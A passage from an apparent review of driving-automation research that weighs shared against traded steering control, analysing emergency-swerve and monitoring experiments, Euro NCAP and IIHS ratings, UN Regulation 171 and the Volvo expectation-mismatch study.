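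Fading the forces prevented the speeding and kept the gain in accuracy. Fourteen of the 24 drivers never went above 125 km/h with this version, so during the test drive they had exactly the same guidance as in the continuous version. Presumably they kept their speed down because they knew the guidance would disappear if they drove fast. The experimenters had explained this and had made each of them exceed 130 km/h in training. A car dealer is unlikely to give buyers the same training.

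De Winter replies that a system that limits engine power could make speeding impossible. That's true, but the same limiter would work in a car with shared steering, so it gives no reason to prefer traded control. Simulator drivers also went faster with adaptive cruise control, which trades control of speed. The speed result is evidence against guidance compared with manual driving, but it is little help in judging whether sharing is better or worse than trading.

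De Winter also objects that shared steering might erode driving skill, since research on motor skills has found that physically guiding people's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. He suggests that it could erode skill faster than traded control does, because drivers would keep switching between cars that feel different. Nobody has tested this. His objection about mode awareness is better founded. As the spring model implies, a driver who agrees with the controller cannot tell from the wheel alone whether the assistance is on. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which de Winter counts as shared control, needs status lights for this reason.

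### Swerving with one second to spare

De Winter's most impressive numbers come from emergencies. In *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions*, Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues (2020) put 48 people aged 20 to 30 in a fixed-base simulator. Participants steered by hand at a constant 60 km/h. Occasionally a pedestrian, a deer or another vehicle entered the lane from the right and stopped, leaving about one second to avoid it. The automation then switched on and swerved left.

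The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 16. With full automation, the simulator ignored drivers' steering during the swerve, although the wheel still moved in their hands. With strong or weak guidance, the wheel stayed connected, and the car followed the steering angle that the driver and the motor produced together. In the spring model, the automation's stiffness was about 0.32 Nm per degree for strong guidance and 0.10 for weak.

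The experimenters told all drivers that the automation would always help. It helped with the first eight obstacles each driver met, or 128 per group. In the last run, it failed without warning. For half of each group, it did nothing when an obstacle appeared, and for the other half, it swerved into oncoming traffic when there was nothing to avoid. The table shows how many of these events ended in a collision.

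| What the automation did | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swerved correctly | 0 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 29 of 128 |
| Swerved into traffic for no reason | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Did nothing | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

When the automation was right, startled drivers tended to fight it, and those with weak guidance overpowered it. When it swerved into traffic, most drivers with weak guidance avoided a crash because they could overpower it. Some drivers with strong guidance reported that they had recognised the false swerve but found the wheel too hard to turn back in time. The differences in the last row may be due to chance, because each group had only eight drivers in that condition.

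Two of the results for full automation were certain in advance. The researchers had programmed it to avoid every obstacle when it worked and to cause a collision when it swerved wrongly, and the driver could do nothing in either case. The experiment therefore measures how much a driver helps or hinders an automated swerve, not how good automated steering is.

### Collisions per thousand emergencies

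De Winter turns these results into a forecast. Suppose that the automation swerves correctly in 99% of emergencies and into traffic in the other 1%. With weak guidance, the expected number of collisions in 1,000 emergencies is

990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 224 + 4 = 228

The same calculation gives 55 for strong guidance and 10 for full automation. He adds that full automation would still have the better result if it were only 75% reliable.

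To check this, let f be the share of emergencies in which the automation swerves into traffic. The expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies are then

full automation = 1,000f

strong guidance = 47 + 828f

weak guidance = 227 + 148f

| Reliability | Full automation | Strong guidance | Weak guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | 55 | 228 |
| 90% | 100 | 130 | 241 |
| 75% | 250 | 254 | 264 |
| 70% | 300 | 295 | 271 |

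De Winter is right about 75% reliability, but only by a small margin. The ranking reverses completely as reliability falls from about 73.6% to 72.7%, and below that weak guidance is the safest and full automation the most dangerous. The point at which the ranking reverses is also very uncertain because there were so few drivers. If one fewer of the eight drivers with weak guidance had crashed during the false swerve, weak guidance would have the fewest collisions at 75% reliability, with 232.

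The best level of automation also depends on how the automation fails. If it fails by doing nothing, full automation is best only above about 84% reliability, strong guidance is best between about 58% and 84%, and weak guidance is best below that. At 99% reliability, full automation is clearly best however it fails, and a carmaker would presumably not sell a system that was much less reliable.

A more serious problem is that the false swerves happened when there was no emergency. The calculation treats them as 1% of emergencies, but a car can swerve for no reason at any time, and nearly all driving time is uneventful. The comparison therefore depends on how many false swerves occur for each genuine emergency. Suppose that a driver needs an emergency swerve once in ten years and the system always performs it correctly. At the collision rates in the experiment, weak guidance would be safer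 than full automation if the system also swerved for no reason more often than about once in 28 years. This estimate overstates the risk of full automation because it assumes that there is always oncoming traffic to hit. Good engineering might well keep false swerves rare enough anyway, but we can't infer that from a figure of 99% for emergencies.

Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues suggest making the wheel stiff when the automation's confidence is high and loose when it is low. This would help with failures where confidence is low, but would make things worse when the automation is highly confident and wrong, as with the track of tar.

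### From emergencies to routine supervision

The drivers in this experiment steered by hand until the moment of the swerve, and the automation then controlled the car for only a few seconds, whereas a driver supervising partial automation on a motorway might watch it work for half an hour. The researchers had expected drivers with a disconnected wheel to take longer to resume control and found no significant difference, but such a short interruption gives a driver little chance to drift out of the loop.

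The full automation they tested also differs from the automation in partially automated cars. A Level 2 system's safety depends on the driver being able to turn the wheel at any time. Disconnecting the wheel would stop a startled driver from interfering with a good swerve, but it would also remove the only protection against a bad one. Many routine failures, such as a slow drift towards an exit, leave the driver more than a second to respond, so the driver's input is more likely to be useful.

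De Winter calls Abbink's exemption for emergency systems a "no true Scotsman" argument, which protects a claim by defining the counterexamples away. Abbink has the better case here, because most drivers cannot swerve within one second, so such a swerve falls outside the strict definition of sharing. Emergency results can support automatic emergency braking and steering without showing that drivers should hand over the steering for the rest of the journey. But De Winter's broader point, that a driver's input is not always a correction, still holds, because a mistaken driver can pull the car off a good path on an ordinary road too.

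The 11-driver comparison by Bhardwaj and colleagues partly supports both sides. Drivers hit 1.8% of the obstacles with shared control, 3% with the autopilot and 6.7% with active safety, but the overall difference was not statistically significant. When the automation missed an obstacle, drivers hit 2 out of 66 with shared control and 1 out of 66 with the autopilot. Although drivers didn't crash more with the autopilot in those cases, it did worst because they swerved late and wide.

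In the same experiment, the person and the automation each hit none of the obstacles they could detect when driving alone. When they drove together, they hit a few that both could detect: 1 of 198 with shared control, 3 with active safety and 5 with the autopilot. The autopilot, which is closest to today's partial automation, added the most errors, though De Winter could cite all three results as evidence that adding a person adds errors.

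*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment at Delft that compared the two kinds of control during silent failures. Twenty-four people overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-way road at 50 km/h. In every automated run, the automation failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards a collision. With shared control, drivers reacted sooner, used less force at the wheel and kept a larger minimum time to collision.

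This favours sharing, with some reservations. The researchers identified the start of a reaction differently in the two modes, so the reaction times are not strictly comparable, though this does not affect the time to collision. They deliberately used a basic form of traded control with no warnings. The drivers also knew that the automation might fail, which it did about every two minutes. George, Abbink and colleagues treat the results as preliminary.

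### Petermeijer's compromise

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and de Winter disagree mainly because they have different driving environments in mind. De Winter pictures one that automation can handle, or soon will, while Abbink pictures one where it keeps failing in ways nobody foresaw.

Petermeijer bases the choice between sharing and trading control on how much warning the driver will get. Studies have found that drivers often make mistakes when they have only a few seconds to take over, but seldom do when they have plenty of time. He would trade control on a well-mapped motorway section, where a car may be able to issue a takeover request ten seconds ahead and bring itself to a safe stop if the driver does not respond. In a city, where nobody can say in advance how long the driver will have, he would share control, or trade it only if the driver keeps their hands near the wheel.

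He illustrates this with three curves that plot performance against the complexity of the environment. Traded control does best in simple environments, but its performance drops steeply as complexity increases. Manual driving peaks at moderate complexity, because drivers get drowsy on empty roads and overloaded in dense traffic. Shared control stays above manual driving over a wide range, until the environment becomes so complex that the driver has to switch it off. As technology improves, the curve for traded control should shift towards more complex environments.

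Petermeijer based the shapes of these hypothetical curves on general arguments about people and automation, and nobody has measured them. Complexity also has no agreed scale, so a designer cannot use the curves to tell which side of a crossing point a particular road is on.

The compromise is sensible, but the automation's limits can be unclear even in a simple environment. The track of tar lies on an ordinary motorway, where failures are rare and drivers have stopped expecting them. Long warning times help only when the automation can detect that it is about to reach a limit. A car that followed Petermeijer's advice would also have to switch from trading control to sharing it as the road changed, adding another mode boundary. A driver who missed that change would sit back and wait for the car to steer, as Ana did.

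### Level 3 and driverless cars in late 2026

The debaters also disagreed in 2022 about how long drivers would be needed. De Winter pointed to Waymo's driverless cars, Tesla's progress in cities and Mercedes-Benz's announced Level 3 system. He expected that more cars would soon drive themselves on motorways, including changing lanes, without needing the driver. Abbink thought that cars able to drive everywhere without human input were still a long way off, and noted that few manufacturers had committed to Level 3.

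Mercedes has since given up on Level 3 for now. Its Drive Pilot system won approval in Germany at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023, and Mercedes accepted responsibility for crashes while it was active. But 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the system as limited to congested motorways in fair daytime weather, at no more than 64 km/h. Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany or $2,500 a year in the US. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026, and its chief technology officer now plans to skip Level 3 and sell cars that need no driver in some conditions (Level 4) after 2030.

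Other carmakers have also pulled back from Level 3. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW does not offer its Level 3 system on the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand, though it is still developing the technology. Stellantis announced a Level 3 system in February 2025 and then shelved it, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). Analysts quoted in that article blame narrow operating conditions, high costs and infrequent use. None of these reasons concerns how well drivers respond to takeover requests, so these decisions are not evidence that people cannot manage Level 3.

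Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in a German trade magazine, describes robotaxis as advancing while Mercedes and BMW leave Level 3. Mercedes is also testing robotaxis in Abu Dhabi. George and colleagues note that early deployments of fully automated cars have reduced certain types of crash, but that most systems on sale are still Level 2. De Winter was therefore more accurate about driverless cars, and Abbink about the cars people buy.

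Carmakers are instead extending Level 2 to more kinds of road. MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, which replaces Drive Pilot, can change lanes, cross junctions, make turns and respond to traffic lights for a whole journey, but the driver must supervise throughout. Petermeijer thought traded control was poorly suited to city streets, and Abbink rejects it wherever the driver remains responsible. De Winter's best evidence comes from swerves during which the driver could not steer and from cars with no driver, so it does not cover a car that the driver must supervise.

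## The case for monitoring and informing the driver

Carmakers that sell hands-free Level 2 systems take a position between Abbink's and de Winter's. Their cars steer themselves, but the driver stays responsible and has to keep watching the road. A camera checks that the driver is watching, and displays, sounds and vibrations inform the driver about what the car is doing.

The case for this arrangement is that a supervising driver must be attentive all the time but needs their hands on the wheel only occasionally. Holding the wheel does not guarantee attention, since a driver can hold it with one hand and a phone with the other. Guiding forces may even make it easier to look away, because they help keep the car in its lane. If the goal is attention, measuring it directly seems more sensible than keeping the driver steering in the hope of maintaining it.

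Monitoring and informing the driver works only if the car quickly detects when the driver has stopped supervising. The information it gives must also be good enough for an attentive driver to know when to step in.

### Checking that the driver is watching

Many cars detect the driver's hands with a torque sensor, which registers the small twisting forces that hands apply to the steering wheel. A driver who holds the wheel lightly on a straight road may not twist it enough to be detected and so gets a reminder to hold it, while a weight strapped to the rim can register as a hand. Capacitive sensors detect touch instead, but they don't measure where the driver is looking. The NTSB has criticised steering torque as a poor measure of engagement.

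Software can use images from a camera facing the driver to estimate which way the head is turned and where the eyes are pointing. Engineers call a driver who turns their head away an owl, and one who moves only their eyes a lizard. Lizards are harder to detect because the camera has to follow the pupils. Shu (2026) reports in *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* that such cameras are becoming standard in Europe, where all new cars must now warn distracted drivers.

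The software also needs a rule for what counts as distraction. Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol* (2026), from the European body that awards cars safety stars, distinguishes one long look away, repeated short looks, and phone use. Repeated short looks need their own rule because a driver who alternates between two seconds looking at a phone and one second looking at the road would never break a three-second limit, but would spend two thirds of the time looking away from the road.

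When the software classifies the driver as distracted, the car gives reminders that become harder to ignore. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, sets out a typical sequence in its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024). A test driver looks down at the middle of the steering wheel and holds a phone-sized foam block in both hands. For the best marks, the car must give two kinds of alert, such as a light and a sound, within 10 seconds. Within 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin to slow down. It must start slowing within 35 seconds in any case, call for help, and then keep the automation off for the rest of the drive.

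At the test-track speed of 72 km/h, a car covers 200 metres in the first 10 seconds and 700 metres in 35. The sequence can therefore end a long period of inattention, but it can't ensure that the driver is watching when the car starts to follow a track of tar.

Euro NCAP's limits are tighter, although a carmaker may relax them when the automation is on. If the car warns a manual driver after three seconds of looking away, it may wait up to 4.5 seconds in Level 2. The manual limit must still apply in at least one kind of situation where engagement is critical, such as complex traffic. The extra time presumably spares drivers some needless alerts, but it fits badly with the principle that a Level 2 driver has the same duty to watch the road as a manual driver. The habits drivers form over weeks of these warnings may matter more than the exact limit.

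### Which mode is active and what the car will do next

At a minimum, drivers need to know which mode the car is in. Euro NCAP awards up to 25 of its 100 driver-engagement points for how a car indicates its mode. The indicator should always be in the driver's line of sight, whether the driver is driving manually, using cruise control alone or using it with steering assistance. If the system reduces its assistance by itself, for example because a sensor has failed, a sound or vibration should accompany the change on the display.

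The sound matters because drivers overlook displays, as the Tesla drivers did. Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger (2016) review the strengths and weaknesses of signals to each sense in *Supporting the changing driver's task*. A display can carry detailed information that drivers read at their own pace, but too much clutters the display and distracts them. Sounds attract attention, especially from distracted drivers, but they annoy people and compete with the radio. Vibrations feel urgent but can carry only a few distinct messages. Signals that seem more urgent are generally more annoying, although changing the colour of a light can add urgency with little extra annoyance.

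A car can also inform the driver through the sense of balance. *Multimodal Feedback for Passengers of Automated Driving Vehicles* (Wald, 2024), a doctoral project at the Technical University of Munich in cooperation with Audi, describes three studies with 143 participants in a real car on the motorway. The car's chassis could tilt forwards and backwards (pitch) or lean to the side (roll) to signal what the automation was about to do. For example, the car might lean slightly before changing lane, which a driver can feel without looking away from the road. Such signals support the part of mode awareness that Sarter and Woods emphasised, anticipating what the automation will do next.

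Wald compared combinations of visual, auditory and motion feedback, first within single levels of automation and then in a car that switched between levels. In partially automated driving, motion feedback helped drivers monitor the car and made the task easier. In highly automated driving, people who were busy with something else found it distracting. Wald therefore recommends using motion feedback in Level 2 and keeping all feedback to a minimum at higher levels. This might also be useful in a car that offers both, because the modes would feel less alike.

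A real motorway is a more convincing setting than a simulator, but some of the main findings are participants' opinions. Participants perceived the car as more predictable with the motions, which does not show that they predicted its behaviour correctly. They also rated the motions as less meaningful after both hearing them explained and feeling them.

### How close the automation is to its limits

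A reliability display adds what the symbol for lane centering leaves out, by indicating how close the automation is to a limit. Some limits are easy to calculate in advance. The sideways acceleration in a bend is the square of the speed divided by the radius:

a = v² / r

Suppose lane centering can handle a lateral acceleration of up to 3 m/s². At 90 km/h (25 m/s), a bend with a radius of 250 metres requires 25²/250 = 2.5 m/s², but one with a radius of 200 metres requires 3.1 m/s², which is over the limit. A car with a map can calculate this long before it reaches the bend and warn the driver to take over the steering or slow down. Slowing to 80 km/h reduces the requirement for the sharper bend to about 2.5 m/s².

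A French simulator experiment in 2023 tested a display based on this idea with 40 people aged 39 to 65. Half had a basic display of the active functions. The other half also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as the system approached a limit, with a message explaining the cause and what to do. Their steering wheel was stiffer than usual while steering assistance was on, and when the assistance dropped out, they heard two descending notes and felt three jerks in the wheel.

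Everyone read a tutorial on the limits and then drove in three sessions over three weeks. The main test drives, in the first and last sessions, lasted 30 minutes and included 20 situations involving bends, traffic jams, fog or worn lane markings. The automation handled 16 of these normally and reached a limit in the other four. When it reached a limit in a bend or where markings had disappeared, steering assistance switched off while cruise control stayed on, as happened to Ana.

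The researchers compared what the two groups knew about the limits and how well they controlled the car after the automation dropped out.

| Situation | Time the warning was visible | Better knowledge with the fuller display? | Better driving with the fuller display? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp bend | 20 seconds | Yes | No |
| Traffic jam | 8 seconds | Yes | No |
| Worn markings | 3 seconds | No | No |
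| Fog | 3 seconds | No | Reported, but unclear |

Drivers' knowledge improved only when they had time to read the message, and in those cases it did not improve their driving. The only reported improvement in driving came in fog, and it is doubtful. According to the paper's text, drivers strayed less from the lane centre with the fuller display, but the printed averages show that they strayed more (0.43 metres with it and 0.29 metres without it).

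The gains in knowledge were also modest. On a scale where 10 is fully correct, drivers with the fuller display scored 6.2 on whether the automation works in every bend, compared with 4.3 for the others. They scored 3.8 against 2.0 on whether cruise control can always brake enough for a slower vehicle, which is still below the midpoint, so they leaned towards believing that it can. The researchers tested 12 such questions separately, which gave them nearly an even chance of finding at least one significant difference by luck. Drivers showed no benefit from the fuller display on questions about which function would switch off, which come closest to testing mode awareness.

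Practice helped both groups. After losing steering assistance in bends, drivers strayed 0.63 metres in the first session and 0.46 in the last. Where the markings had gone, the distance fell from 1.42 metres to 1.07. The fuller display did not speed up this learning and barely changed how well people coped when the automation stopped, but it did increase trust more over the three weeks. That is a concern because a driver who feels well informed may check less.

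### Hazards ahead

Information about the road can direct a driver's attention to where it is needed. In a driving simulator at the University of Twente, van den Beukel and colleagues compared three interfaces for partial automation. The first gave only audible warnings. The second displayed the system's status and warnings behind the steering wheel. The third used light to direct the driver's attention outside the car, and vibrated the seat when the driver had to intervene.

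The light helped drivers supervise, improving their hazard detection and, in some scenarios, their situation awareness. But neither of the more elaborate interfaces helped them intervene better than the plain sound warnings did. The researchers suspect that the combination of signals in the third interface was annoying enough to be counterproductive. They conclude that supervising and intervening need different kinds of support, which agrees with the French finding that better knowledge did not lead to better driving.

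Vibration can also carry information about hazards. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021), a doctoral thesis at Rice University, studied this in a simulator, where people played the phone game *Fruit Ninja* while a Level 4 system drove. In the first phase, 14 students tried seven vibration patterns from devices strapped to the upper arm, so that Pandey could choose the five they recognised best. In the second phase, each of those five patterns stood for something ahead: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal or a closed road.

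People who received the vibrations answered more questions about the situation correctly than those who didn't, looked up less often and played the game about as well. This is a success for a Level 4 passenger, but in a Level 2 car, looking up less often would be a failure of supervision. The higher scores may also be a poor measure of how well people understood the traffic, because someone who has learned which pattern means roadworks can report roadworks without having seen any.

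Vibrations can also direct drivers' eyes to the surrounding traffic. Pandey describes a study by Telpaz and colleagues in which a vibrating seat indicated where other vehicles were approaching. Drivers responded faster to takeover requests and looked more at their mirrors immediately afterwards.

A vibrating seat or wheel can warn the driver, but it is not haptic shared control, though the two are easily confused because both use the sense of touch. The driver still has to decide what to do and make the whole movement. In terms of the two springs, a vibration has no target angle, so it produces no pull for the driver to follow or resist, and a driver who ignores it leaves the car's path unchanged. The strict definition of sharing excludes vibrations, as it does warning lights. Pandey cites a review of 70 studies by Petermeijer and colleagues, which found that warnings commonly use vibration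 while guidance mostly uses continuous force. Results for vibrating seats are therefore not evidence for or against Abbink's proposal.

### What ratings and regulations count as engagement

IIHS requires the driver's eyes to be on the road and the hands to be on the wheel or ready to grab it, so hands-free systems can earn its top rating. A system that tracks the head and eyes but doesn't detect when the driver's hands are busy misses the top mark for driver monitoring, though it can still be rated good overall. IIHS's *Test protocols and technical information* lists the first version of the criteria, from March 2024.

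IIHS also wants lane centering to stay on while the driver steers within the lane. Its reasoning, which is close to Abbink's, is that drivers learn not to touch the wheel if doing so switches the assistance off. In the test, the driver moves the car to within 30 centimetres of the lane line for five seconds, as if to avoid a pothole, then lets go. A car gets full marks if lane centering stays on throughout. It loses some marks if lane centering pauses and returns within three seconds, and more if the car does not clearly indicate the pause. A car that makes the driver switch lane centering on again rates poor in this category.

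A car starts at zero penalty points and needs fewer than 10 for a good overall rating and fewer than 30 for an acceptable one. Poor cooperative steering adds 10 points, so an otherwise perfect car would still be rated acceptable. Poor driver monitoring adds 30, and a car with no monitoring is rated poor overall. Of the first 14 systems tested, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024). Each category had at least one system that did well, which IIHS took as a sign that the fixes already exist.

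Euro NCAP's current protocol, from July 2026, puts more weight on cooperative steering. It gives 20 points for monitoring the driver's gaze and phone use and only five for detecting hands on the wheel. Systems that rely on torque alone cannot earn those five. Another 25 points depend on how the car responds when the driver steers. Lane centering has to keep assisting while the driver avoids a pothole and resume by itself after a lane change. Steering should take little torque, ideally no more than 2.5 Nm.

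A car whose lane centering switches off when the driver steers around a pothole can earn at most five of those 25 points. Because that is less than half, the car also loses all its driver monitoring points in Euro NCAP's main star rating. A hands-free car with an excellent camera loses at most five points. Euro NCAP also caps a car's credit for assistance at its score for driver engagement, so a car with 90 points for assistance and 70 for engagement is credited with only 70 for assistance.

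Neither organisation, then, treats monitoring and shared steering as alternatives. A car can let drivers take their hands off the wheel and still share the steering when they intervene. But the driver then feels the automation's forces only during those interventions, far less often than Abbink has in mind.

These ratings are advice to buyers, whereas UN Regulation No. 171 sets legal conditions for approving "driver control assistance systems" in the countries that apply it. The current version, which includes a first series of amendments, has been in force since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025) and provides for requests to put hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a proposed supplement that would let cars omit these requests on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

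Governments adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. Because of the six-month period for objections, it was not yet in force in early December. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, it will allow a car to start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it on other roads. In return, the system will have to check that the driver is looking ahead. IIHS gives a poor mark in its lane-change category to any car that changes lanes without the driver's involvement.

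According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, China and Norway asked during the negotiations whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the drafting group replied that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring rules but worried that the systems were coming too close to automated driving.

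European Union member states could vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to approve Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Reuters' *France to support authorisation of Tesla's assisted driving technology at EU level* (2026) reports that France will vote in favour. ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) warns that approval could bring hands-off driving to cities and rural roads.

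### Watching the road with the wrong expectation

ETSC's main objection to the new UN rules is that eye trackers cannot detect when a driver is looking at the road but thinking about something else. A more serious problem is a driver who is concentrating on the road but expects the wrong thing. Drivers have crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. A driver who wrongly believes that the car will brake for a broken-down van passes every test in these protocols. Their eyes are on the road and their hands are free, so the camera would not trigger a reminder. Even a reminder would only tell them to watch the road, which they are already doing.

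Defenders of monitoring can fairly reply that a driver who isn't looking can't respond, whatever they believe. A camera that gets drivers to put down their phones is worth having even if it can't detect what they believe. On this view, the displays should correct mistaken beliefs.

But the displays depend on the same sensors as the automation. A reliability display can warn of a sharp bend because the car can calculate the limit, but if the camera has identified a track of tar as a lane marking with high confidence, the display will reassure the driver while the car follows the tar. A force at the wheel would pull towards the tar however high the software's confidence was, and this is the best argument for preferring forces to reliability displays. A screen showing the lane markings the camera has detected could also reveal the error, but only if the driver looked down and compared it with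 the road.

Euro NCAP's 25 points for consumer information are the only requirements aimed directly at what drivers expect. A system earns ten of these if its name includes a word such as "assist" and avoids words such as "auto" and "pilot". The rest depend on accurate advertising, a quick start guide and a handbook that explains the limits. The assessors check what the carmaker has published but don't test whether drivers know what the car will brake for.

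## Do hands on the wheel keep a driver ready to act?

Some drivers watch an obstacle until they hit it because they expect the car to avoid it. Researchers at Volvo saw 21 of 76 people do this on a test track near Gothenburg. They required some of the 76 to hold the steering wheel and allowed the others to let go, so the results also show whether holding it helped.

### Thirty minutes without a fault

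*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes three experiments with 106 drivers. The 76 drivers took part in two of these, and Pipkorn and colleagues later timed each driver's reactions from the videos.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car along a rural road at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat imitated a highly reliable Level 2 system, using the Wizard of Oz method.

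The experimenters took several steps to keep participants engaged. Before the drive, they explained what the system could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixty participants learned this in a classroom session and 16 from written instructions. The experimenters asked all participants to supervise continuously and told them they could steer or brake at any time. Anyone who looked away for too long or too often got a message to watch the road. Participants who had to hold the wheel also got a message if they let go for more than five seconds, and heard a sound after ten.

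After 30 minutes, the participant's car rounded a curve and came over a crest, and an object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag, came into view in the lane about 11 seconds ahead. About three seconds later, the lead car hid the object again, then swerved out of the lane and left the participant's car heading for it, about 60 metres and three seconds away. The participant's car did not brake or give a warning.

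All but one of the participants kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds, yet 28% hit the object. None of the drivers who crashed had braked; about half of them steered, but too late, and a third never touched the wheel.

Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30) as the garbage bag (13 of 46). Some might have chosen to hit the bag because running over one does little harm, but that cannot explain the crashes with the car.

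### Comparing the two groups

The table shows how many drivers crashed, depending on whether they had to hold the wheel.

| | Inflatable car | Garbage bag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to hold the wheel | 5 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 9 of 30 |
| Could let go | 3 of 15 | 9 of 31 | 12 of 46 |

The crash rate was 30% for drivers who had to hold the wheel and 26% for those who could let go. With groups this small, the uncertainty around the difference is large:

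difference = 9/30 − 12/46 = 0.300 − 0.261 = 0.039

standard error = √(0.300 × 0.700/30 + 0.261 × 0.739/46) ≈ 0.106

95% interval = 0.039 ± 1.96 × 0.106 ≈ −0.17 to +0.25

The result is therefore compatible with anything from a 17-point reduction in the crash rate to a 25-point increase. If holding the wheel halved the rate, from 26% to 13%, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in four. Researchers would need about 145 drivers in each group for an 80% chance of finding it. The experiment shows that holding the wheel does not prevent all such crashes, but does not rule out that holding it prevents half of them.

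The groups also differed because 16 of the 46 drivers who could let go came from the earlier experiment, where they had received less instruction and all encountered the garbage bag. Some of the 46 may also have held the wheel by choice, which would make any benefit of requiring hands on the wheel look smaller. The drivers who encountered the inflatable car are easier to compare because they all came from the later experiment. Among them, the hands-on group crashed slightly more often.

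There was also no sign that holding the wheel made drivers react faster. Among the 60 drivers in the later experiment, those who had to hold the wheel typically began to steer 1.31 seconds before reaching the object, while those who could let go began earlier, at 1.58 seconds. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

The reason may be that drivers had plenty of time to move their hands. Half of them in each group had shown surprise by about 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, when it had only just disappeared behind the lead car. Their delay came from deciding that they had to act, not from reaching for the wheel, which takes a fraction of a second.

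### What the drivers expected

Afterwards, participants rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 with low trust or the four in between did. Drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.91 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.10 seconds for those with high trust.

Drivers rated their trust after the event, so those who crashed may have reported high trust to excuse the crash. The same doubt applies to the finding that 95% of them had expected the car to act. But 25 drivers who avoided the object also reported high trust, and they had no crash to excuse. Victor and colleagues call the problem an expectation mismatch and conclude that engagement depends on drivers understanding the need to act, as well as on where their eyes and hands are.

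*Great expectations* (Engström, Bärgman and colleagues, 2018) offers an explanation for how an expectation can hold back a driver who sees the obstacle clearly. Trent Victor, who led the Volvo experiments, is a co-author. The explanation draws on predictive processing, a neuroscience theory in which the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report and responds to the prediction error, the difference between the prediction and what they do report. A person can remove the error by changing the prediction or by acting to make it come true.

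A driver who is manually following another car at a steady distance predicts that the car ahead will stay the same size in their view. If it starts to grow, which researchers call looming, the driver gets a prediction error and brakes until the growth stops. A driver who is used to adaptive cruise control has often seen the car ahead grow a little before their own car slowed down. They now predict that amount of looming, so it produces no error and no urge to brake. They get a prediction error only when the looming exceeds what the automation normally allows.

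By then it may be too late. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² from 70 km/h (19.4 m/s) needs

19.4² / (2 × 8) ≈ 24 metres

to stop, which it covers in 1.2 seconds at its initial speed. An automated car could therefore wait until 1.2 seconds before impact and still stop in time. Few drivers would expect it to brake that late, but someone who believes that it will brake hard sees no proof to the contrary until then.

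In this theory, trust is a driver's confidence in a prediction. Looking at the road reduces uncertainty, so drivers who trust the car check the road less. The theory would also explain why the instructions had so little effect. The brain tunes its predictions mainly through exposure, and in thirty minutes of faultless driving the drivers had encountered nothing like the objects in the lane they were warned about.

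A simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues supports this account. When the car ahead braked and adaptive cruise control failed without warning, drivers took longer to brake than those using ordinary cruise control, which never slows down for traffic. Both groups had presumably taken their feet off the pedals, so the delay more likely came from expecting the car to slow itself than from the distance their feet had to move.

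The theory explains less well why 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the object. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers were still predicting looming from moment to moment, while those who crashed were following the traffic only in a general way. This fits with where the drivers looked in the seconds before the object appeared. Those who crashed had their eyes on the road about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for those who avoided it. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and nobody measured what the drivers were predicting.

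### When the driver is busy with something else

*Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) found a clear benefit from holding the wheel. The study divided 91 university students into seven groups, each using a desktop driving simulator differently. Two groups supervised Level 2 automation at 70 km/h, one with a hand on the wheel and the other with both hands off.

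Everyone also had to do a memory task on a laptop beside the simulator. A digit appeared, then a row of question marks, and the participant had to click the digit they had just seen. The drive took less than three minutes. A fallen tree blocked the lane after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after two, and the automation did not respond to either. Drivers had about five seconds to respond to the tree and two to respond to the motorcycle. The table shows how many did nothing.

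| | No response to tree | No response to motorcycle | Time visually distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands off | 10 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 76% |
| Hand on the wheel | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 74% |

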